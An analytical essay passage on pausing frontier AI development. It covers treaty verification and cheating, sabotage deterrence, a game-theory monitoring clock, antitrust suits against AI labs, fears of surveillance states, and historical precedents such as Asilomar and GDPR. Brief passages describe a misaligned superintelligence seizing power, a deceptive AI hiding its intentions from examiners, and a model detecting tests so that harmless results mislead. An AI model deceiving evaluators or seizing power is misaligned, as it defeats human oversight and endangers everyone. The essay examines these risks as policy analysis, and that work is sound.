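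Alexander thinks such a deal would work for only a decade or two. Treaties between rivals tend to break down, and he cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few machines that no inspector could find. If solving alignment takes longer, as MIRI's researchers fear, a treaty would need effective restrictions on research.

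Readers of *AI 2040* argued about how open that research should be. Plan A would make AI developers' ideas public. One reader feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to limit advanced work to researchers with security clearance, watched by officials from both countries. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The deal would be hard to keep after such a discovery whether research was open or secret, so delaying the discovery matters a lot. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms without banning researchers from sharing ideas.

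### How an agreement could backfire

The obvious way to cheat is to hide chips. According to Alexander, a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But that estimate is shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions. A secret laboratory that stole an advanced model would also start much further ahead.

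A covert programme would probably be small, which would limit the danger. But its staff would work without outside scrutiny and have reason to hurry before anyone found them.

Military exemptions could also put work beyond outside scrutiny without anyone breaking the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) says that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices faces severe political obstacles in sensitive areas such as weapons. Few armies would let a rival's inspectors examine their drones, so a treaty would probably exempt some military uses. An exemption for running finished models in weapons might do limited harm, because inspectors could still watch the large training runs. Exempting military data centres would be much worse, because governments could move frontier work there and rivals would have to guess what they were doing.

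Inspectors can also accuse a country that is complying. Suppose that each year 5 per cent of countries cheat, and inspectors catch a third of them but wrongly accuse 2 per cent of those that comply. Slightly more than half of all accusations would then be false. These numbers are invented, but when cheating is rare, even a low error rate can make most accusations false. Mistakes are especially likely in enforcing the restrictions on research, because an inspector may have to decide whether an experiment leads towards superintelligence. If every accusation restarts the race, false ones could end the agreement more often than cheating does.

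### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call one form of this restraint "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country tempted to seek world dominance through AI would hold back because it would expect rivals to sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres.

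The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. Under the nuclear doctrine, a country can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge from incomplete intelligence when the rival's research has gone too far. It may act too late or attack a harmless project. Damaging a data centre also leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the model elsewhere. Gan cites another objection, from Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. For example, a country might spread its training over many sites or protect them better.

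A false accusation of cheating is also far more dangerous if the response is a missile strike. Striking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, which might be a catastrophe even if the AI inside was safe. Inspections would reduce the guesswork about who is cheating, so a treaty might make attacks less likely even between countries that kept the option of attacking.

### The agreement clock

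A milder response to cheating is to resume development. Gan uses game theory to ask when that threat would be enough. Two countries agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each pays for monitoring and then decides whether to cheat. If the monitors expose a cheat in time, the other country resumes and both are back in a race. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
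|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that cheats risks a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

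How much monitoring this takes depends on how long a secret programme needs to catch up with the halted leader. If that takes *w* months, monitoring has to be good enough to expose a cheat at an average rate of

*m* = ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

times a month. At the start of the pause *w* is 12 months, so *m* is 0.032, or one exposure in about 31 months on average. Compute keeps growing during the pause, however, and a programme that starts later can use more of it. After 18 months, *w* has fallen to 7.1 months and *m* has to be 0.054.

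Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That level of *m* deters cheating only while *w* is at least 6.9 months, and *w* falls below this at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

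Small changes in the assumptions move this date a lot:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
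| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer, which raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the game stops at month 31.8 because the 36-month pause is about to end and a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts, not because cooperation fails.

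This kind of deterrence is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Even at the start of the pause, the two countries would pay for at most a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time.

### How much risk would a mutual pause remove?

The potential benefit of a mutual pause is large. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 6.7 per cent, and a 12-month pause cuts it to 27 per cent. These figures assume that both countries comply and that the first to complete its takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI. If both countries carry on until they finish, the 24-month pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent. If takeoff is slower, at 36 months, and the danger ends when the first country finishes, the risk falls from 87 to 26 per cent.

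In the main example, the pause lasts 36 months and cooperation holds only until month 18.9. With the same payoffs, a 24-month pause could hold to its end, because a country that began cheating in month 17 would need a little over seven months to catch up, and the leader would restart after seven. Plan A's five-year pause would be vulnerable for most of its length unless monitoring became cheaper or the countries had more to gain from complying.

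Those payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The game also assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40 per cent if both race, which is much less dangerous than the takeoff scenario. With the scenario's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to retaliate isn't credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the countries gain less by cooperating, and at the usual cost of monitoring the agreement fails almost immediately. The 18.9-month figure therefore can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would last.

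Some of the other assumptions may exaggerate the appeal of cheating. In the game, overtaking the paused leader counts as a victory in itself. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited all 36 months, the leader would still complete its takeoff first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower can use it to coerce its rival.

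The clock is also based on the assumption that a secret programme benefits from the growth of compute. Under MIRI's draft or Plan A, new chips would go to monitored sites, so a hidden programme would have trouble growing. A government could expel the inspectors and seize those chips, but its rival would know at once. If chip tracking worked, it could therefore slow the clock considerably.

However, the game leaves out false accusations and the harm that inspections can do to security. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less safe. For example, an inspector who can see whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how the permitted models work.

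Cheating doesn't necessarily make the world worse off than an open race. If the follower cheated from the start and the leader resumed after a year, the result would be the same as a one-year pause by the leader alone, which in this scenario is still less dangerous than racing. But the leader might lose some of its power, which would probably concern its government more than the global level of danger.

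### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Gan's game assumes that both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when that would be true. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely.

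The result depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and they are fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. According to the model's formulas, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, a mutual pause is stable, but only if the states trust each other to pause, because each should race if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races.

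Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning by sprinting. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other gambles on overtaking it, and this is when the leader's restraint is easiest to exploit.

A government that took the risk of extinction seriously would surely rate extinction as more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For such governments, the problem is trust, and inspections could help. Roussel and colleagues also list threats of sabotage among the mechanisms that might lead both states to pause. But their game has only one decision, so no state can promise to pause and then cheat. They also treat pausing as perfectly safe, leaving out the other dangers that build up during a long pause.

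The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Most of its evidence is open letters, polls and government safety initiatives from 2023 and 2024. President Trump's dismissal of such warnings in September 2026 is evidence against this claim. In the paper's model, a state acts on how dangerous it believes AI to be, so a government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated will race even if they are correct.

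### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk, but they have not announced anything like either plan. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. That month, Trump spoke of "some joint guardrails" but did not say what they were.

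Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures that create confidence and transparency. An incident channel could be one of these. It would give a government that suspected cheating a way to ask for an explanation before restarting the race or attacking, though it couldn't detect a hidden data centre.

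## Could restrictions concentrate power or become permanent?

The more completely a restriction binds everyone, the less its supporters have to fear from rivals and cheats. But some companies will own the strongest models when it starts, and someone has to enforce it and decide when it ends. Critics fear that restrictions would entrench the leading companies, give governments dangerous powers or never be lifted. These are separate problems, and a pause that avoids one may be more likely to cause another.

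### Would a freeze protect today's leaders?

When the heads of the largest AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, smaller developers suspected it would benefit those companies. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". His institute, which develops open-source AI and is backed by the United Arab Emirates, has a model he puts about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the few developers that already have the most compute, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out of a market can only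 sell themselves to a larger rival or close.

These developers have commercial reasons to object, but they may still be right, depending on the rule. If everyone has to stop where they are, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind, but if the rule is a ceiling on capability, everyone else can catch up once the leaders reach it.

A limit on compute could protect the leading developers more than a simple freeze would. The treaty drafted at MIRI would let people keep using existing models but limit new training runs to about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Owners of stronger models could keep selling them, but a newcomer could not legally use the same amount of compute to train an equal. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the draft, newcomers could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months, but the treaty would also restrict the research needed to do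 so.

Market power mainly means higher prices and less choice, which isn't a catastrophe. Fewer developers might reduce the danger, because they could agree on precautions more easily. The danger rises if the leading developers become too influential to regulate, or if a small group can use very capable AI to seize power.

An open race could also concentrate power. Few companies can keep tripling their spending every year to keep up. If AI also speeds up AI research, a company six months ahead might widen its lead until no one could catch up, whereas a freeze would keep the lead at about six months.

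### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription.

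The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the proposals in Amodei's essay on the day he published it. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the endorsements as acceptance. They rely on the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

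None of the companies commented immediately. Amodei's essay had already acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. SpaceXAI then tried to separate from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November a judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

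Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies may test models together and share information about threats. Courts judge such cooperation by a "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The firm considers this a weak defence for an agreement between competitors to slow innovation, so such an agreement is legally riskier than joint safety testing.

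If the plaintiffs win, a company that wants a slower pace can slow down alone and risk falling behind less careful rivals, or it can ask the government to slow everyone down. The suit might therefore protect smaller developers from a private agreement but make a government restriction more likely.

Another group of plaintiffs wants much more restraint. In November, four non-profit organisations asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. An order that bound only these five companies would hardly entrench them, because every other developer would be free to catch up.

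### Would enforcement need a police state?

Belrose thinks the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptably high risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. Quintin Pope, who also took part in the 2023 debate, argued that AI already tends to centralise power and that policy shouldn't make this worse.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that a ban could lead to tyranny. A country that ignored the ban could become enormously rich. Governments can't even eliminate tax havens, which gain far less from refusing to cooperate. Enforcing the ban in every country for decades would therefore probably take a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

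That government would also have to watch more and more computers as training got cheaper. Barnett calculated that about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Algorithms improve largely through small experiments and published papers, so the government would have to control what researchers write as well. Barnett quotes a scheme that Bostrom imagined for a world with cheap and catastrophic technologies. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and officers investigate whenever software detects something suspicious.

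Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of that. He cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell as a warning. In the late 1940s, Russell wanted to threaten Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, because he thought nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable. It wasn't inevitable, though the world's survival doesn't show that the risk was small.

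One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. He also said his argument holds either way, because a long pause would either fail or require tyranny. But a worldwide tyranny, which might last for centuries, would be worse than a failed pause, which would restart the race, possibly with an overhang.

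Supporters of a pause can also reply that it doesn't require watching everyone. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would mainly watch large data centres and, at most, tens of thousands of AI researchers.

The reply gets weaker as training needs less compute. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, then after about eight years someone could train it on the 16 chips that their draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. If progress were half as fast, this would take about 16 years. Better chips would shorten either period.

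Making chips scarce wouldn't help for long either. Barnett supposed that an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, and found that ordinary progress in chips could offset the higher price within a decade. He also cited a very uncertain estimate, from research on computer vision, that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every nine months. Together, the two trends would offset the higher price in about two years.

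A pause of a few years could rely mostly on inspecting data centres, but a pause of several decades would probably need much more surveillance, unless researchers solved alignment first or found good defences against small AI projects. The argument that a pause could lead to tyranny is therefore much stronger against an indefinite treaty than against a short one.

A government that exempts itself from a pause, even a short one, can gain dangerous powers. Bostrom warns that a military exemption would reduce democratic oversight and could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. He thinks an international ban on all frontier development might avoid this, since no government could keep its own programme.

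Pope's premise also counts against an unrestricted race. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but sufficiently capable AI could replace them. The first state or company to build superintelligence might then have more power than any inspector, and if the system was misaligned, the AI itself would have that power. Under a treaty, rival governments would at least watch each other's data centres. Whether a race or a treaty is more dangerous depends on how likely each kind of takeover is, and neither Belrose nor Barnett estimates that.

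### Would a short pause ever end?

Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one or set standards so strict that no developer could meet them.

Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A deceptive system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. If developers had to prove safety before release, he doubts that any of them could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, giving governments more reason to fear a sudden jump in capabilities, so they might extend the pause again. People who wanted to keep their jobs or disliked change could also campaign to keep the ban.

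Bostrom adds a psychological mechanism, hyperbolic discounting, in which people give far more weight to what happens immediately than to anything later. He compares it to someone who has decided to swim but won't get into the cold water. In a made-up example, launching superintelligence brings 10 units of fear and risk immediately and 15 units of benefit later. The people in charge count anything in the future at half its value. Launching today is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 to them, so they wait. Launching next year seems worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so they plan to do it then. A year later they face the same calculation and postpone again.

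A pause could also go on forever without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each of them may be better off waiting a few decades. By then, others will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent a permanent pause, since some developer would launch its AI. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body free to choose the launch date. Competition from rivals outside a pause therefore limits how long it can last, unless the pause is designed to remove that competition. Belrose expected countries outside the pause to force an early end, while Barnett expected the pause to be extended. A single pause can't fail in both ways, but each of them could be right about a different pause.

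Governments could also state in advance what would let development resume. Estimating that the risk is below some level is easier than proving safety. MIRI's draft would require years of proven success in alignment, which is closer to what Barnett fears. David Manheim replied to Barnett that strict limits on dangerous systems should indeed be permanent, but that regulators could allow particular kinds of AI once experts found them safe. He added that governments need to have a way to stop development already in place when an emergency starts, because it would then be too late to build one. Barnett favours licences for deploying powerful AI, but a licence that required proof of safety would have the same problem as the indefinite pause he fears.

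A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so anyone who wants to extend the pause has to win a vote. Legislators can still renew the law every time. Requiring regulators to publish their evidence before each renewal would help with this. Legislators can also let the law expire during an unrelated political fight, before researchers have finished their work, which would release the whole overhang at once. Lifting the limits in stages would help prevent that sudden release.

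A permanent ban increases the danger only if AI would have removed other risks. Suppose the ban prevents a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, but superintelligence would have ended every other threat. If those threats carry a combined risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, their cumulative risk reaches 10 per cent after about 105 years. Beyond that point, the ban has increased the overall risk. At 1 per cent a year, perhaps because existing AI helps people build weapons, this takes about ten and a half years. If the ban prevents a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, the two periods are about 690 and 69 years.

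A later government could lift a ban that had lasted too long, unless enforcing the ban had destroyed the institutions needed to lift it. An AI race can also have a permanent result, because nobody may be able to reverse a takeover by a superintelligent AI or by the people who control it.

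## What happened when other risky technologies were restricted?

Much of the argument about pausing AI rests on models with assumed numbers. But governments and scientists have restricted other technologies they considered dangerous, and in some cases we can see what happened next. For each case, we need to know what the restriction covered, whether the work slowed down, whether it moved elsewhere or went secret, and whether the danger fell. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a restriction can stop the work it targeted without making people safer.

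### The recombinant-DNA pause

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg gave up the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) credits Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory, with the plan that led to a first conference on such hazards in 1973. That same year, new methods made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms.

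In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists to voluntarily stop two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* describes them, the first put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The second combined such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, though they still deferred the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

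*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for MIRI, is the fullest assessment for people worried about AI. Everyone appears to have obeyed the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, so the work slowed and didn't move elsewhere. But the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so the pause could hardly have reduced it. The main benefit was a side effect of the new rules, which forced researchers coming from other disciplines to learn how to handle microorganisms.

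If the danger had been real, the rules might not have been enough. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. The weakened *E. coli* that biologists developed for these experiments was also better at surviving than they had believed.

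Unlike the AI pause Barnett fears, the restriction did not become permanent. The rules loosened as evidence of safety came in, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Biologists could collect that evidence by experimenting under containment. AI researchers can test a model too, but a harmless result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect the test.

Grace's evidence comes largely from histories of the period and participants' recollections, including those of organisers who had reason to be proud of the Asilomar conference. A violation that nobody published would probably not appear in that evidence. The conference also excluded military uses, although one working group recommended banning them by treaty.

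### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Individual scientists had organised the conference, but states negotiated the convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate.

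The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian work. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used new genetic methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

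In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims' locations and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme.

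The treaty failed to stop the Soviet work, but that doesn't mean it backfired. The Soviet programme was older than the treaty and might have grown anyway. Without the treaty, the United States and other countries might also have returned to making biological weapons, and accidents could have happened in many places. But a government that trusted the treaty had less reason to prepare defences, and secrecy kept the people of Sverdlovsk from learning what had made their neighbours ill. Nobody can say with confidence whether the treaty raised or lowered the total danger. Most of what historians know about the programme comes from defectors, former staff and incomplete archives.

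For AI, the case gives more reason to doubt agreements without inspections than a treaty with inspectors, like MIRI's draft. It suggests that a large country can hide the work of thousands of scientists for years if its rivals can't look inside the buildings.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch, so researchers can learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 two groups announced they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

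In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause initially affected about twenty projects, but the NIH exempted roughly half of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

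The first pause therefore slowed some American work, but it covered only federal money, so private funders and other governments could continue. Officials also had to decide which experiments counted. In 2016 they ruled that work on hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, part of an NIH-funded project, fell outside the pause. The same experiment can teach people how to prevent a danger and how to create it, which is also true of safety and capability research in AI.

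No one knows whether the danger fell. Finding out would require knowing how likely the paused experiments were to cause an outbreak, and how much the knowledge from them would have helped to prevent one. Laboratory-made pandemics are too rare for anyone to compare their frequency before, during and after a three-year pause. A pause on AI would have the same problem. If it lasted three years without a catastrophe, both supporters and opponents could say they had expected this.

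### Nuclear power and the coal that replaced it

Governments have restricted nuclear power with safety rules that make reactors more expensive to build, and some have closed working reactors. The effect of the rules on cost is hard to isolate. American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, but wages, interest rates and construction delays changed along with the rules. Closures are easier to study because they happen on known dates and the electricity has to come from somewhere else.

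After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) applied machine learning to hourly records of power plant operations to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

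They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. An earlier draft gave a higher figure of $12 billion. According to its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), over 70 per cent of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, which works out to about $8 million per death.

The closures also lowered the risk of a nuclear accident. If an accident would kill 10,000 people, the closures would have had to remove an 11 per cent annual chance of one to offset 1,100 extra deaths a year. If there were only a quarter as many extra deaths, the figure would still be almost 3 per cent. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors Germany closed first would have had about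 a 0.1 per cent chance of one each year. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

The study's main weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. The results depend on a simulation of the electricity market and on estimates of how pollution affects health, and the estimated cost fell considerably between the draft and the published version. The broad conclusion still seems sound, because reversing it would require an accident risk many times higher than the historical record suggests.

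Germany's nuclear phase-out may not strictly count as a backfire, since it did make a nuclear catastrophe there less likely. But it replaced a rare danger that everyone notices with steady deaths that few people connect with the policy. An AI rule could have a similar effect if it made a closely watched model unavailable and led its users to switch to a less safe one.

### Europe's data protection law

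The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and lets regulators fine them up to €20 million or 4 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law addresses loss of privacy, which is far from a catastrophe, but economists have measured its effects in unusual detail, including on companies it kept from entering the market.

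*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store quarterly from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, but these were little used, with a combined market share of only 3.3 per cent. The fall in new apps mattered more. Their number dropped by 47.2 per cent, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40 per cent. Developers evidently couldn't predict which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future successes almost as often as failures. Using a model of how people choose between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

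Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Oxford, doubt in *Response* that the law caused the disappearances. They point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps in 2018. One drop, of 116,654 apps in a day, came on 29 March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps from its store, had no comparable drop in its total.

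Their objection is strong for apps that left the store but weaker for new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. They also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

The study lacks a comparison group. The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, and apps by developers in six non-EU countries disappeared at similar rates to European ones. Something else that affected the whole industry could therefore explain part of the fall in entry. The paper was also released as a working paper, without peer review.

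Privacy improved somewhat. Before the law, about 50 per cent of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts. Afterwards about 44 per cent did, but the share was already falling, and allowing for that trend leaves a drop of only 2.3 percentage points.

Websites provide a better test. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) used 32 months of data on 294 publishers to compare those that had to follow the law with those that did not. Tracking increased in both groups, but the law left each publisher that had to follow it with about four fewer trackers than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.79 per cent. The largest effect was on trackers that collect and share personal data. Someone who looked only at European sites might have concluded that the law had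 failed, because tracking there grew after it was introduced.

The comparison could still understate the effect, because some companies outside Europe changed their practices too. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews evidence that foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes complied better than European ones, perhaps because the fines depend on global revenue. In this case the rules spread abroad, the opposite of what the selection argument predicts. A government that controls a large market could try the same with AI, though it would have little power over a developer that sells nothing there.

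Johnson also reports that the law hurt smaller firms more than larger ones and made the market for data services more concentrated. This supports smaller AI developers' fear that rules for everyone may favour today's leaders.

### The five cases side by side

| Restriction | Did the work slow? | Did it move or go secret? | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75 | Yes, for about seven months | No known cases | There was little to reduce, but laboratories became safer |
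| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Not in the Soviet Union | Yes, into a large secret programme | Unclear |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Partly, with many exemptions | Other funders could continue | Nobody has measured it |
| German nuclear closures from 2011 | Yes, by law | Coal and imports replaced much of the output | Accident risk fell, but deaths from air pollution rose |
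| EU data protection law, 2018 | Entry of new apps fell by about half, though the cause is partly disputed | No, the rules spread abroad | A little, compared with having no law |

### What made restrictions hold

Several researchers have collected cases in which people held back from a promising technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for narrower cases, in which someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others.

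The largest example may be geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the forgone value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. So even enormous benefits don't guarantee that anyone will build a technology. But a company can sell a better AI model the day it builds it, whereas no company can sell a cooler climate, which benefits everybody.

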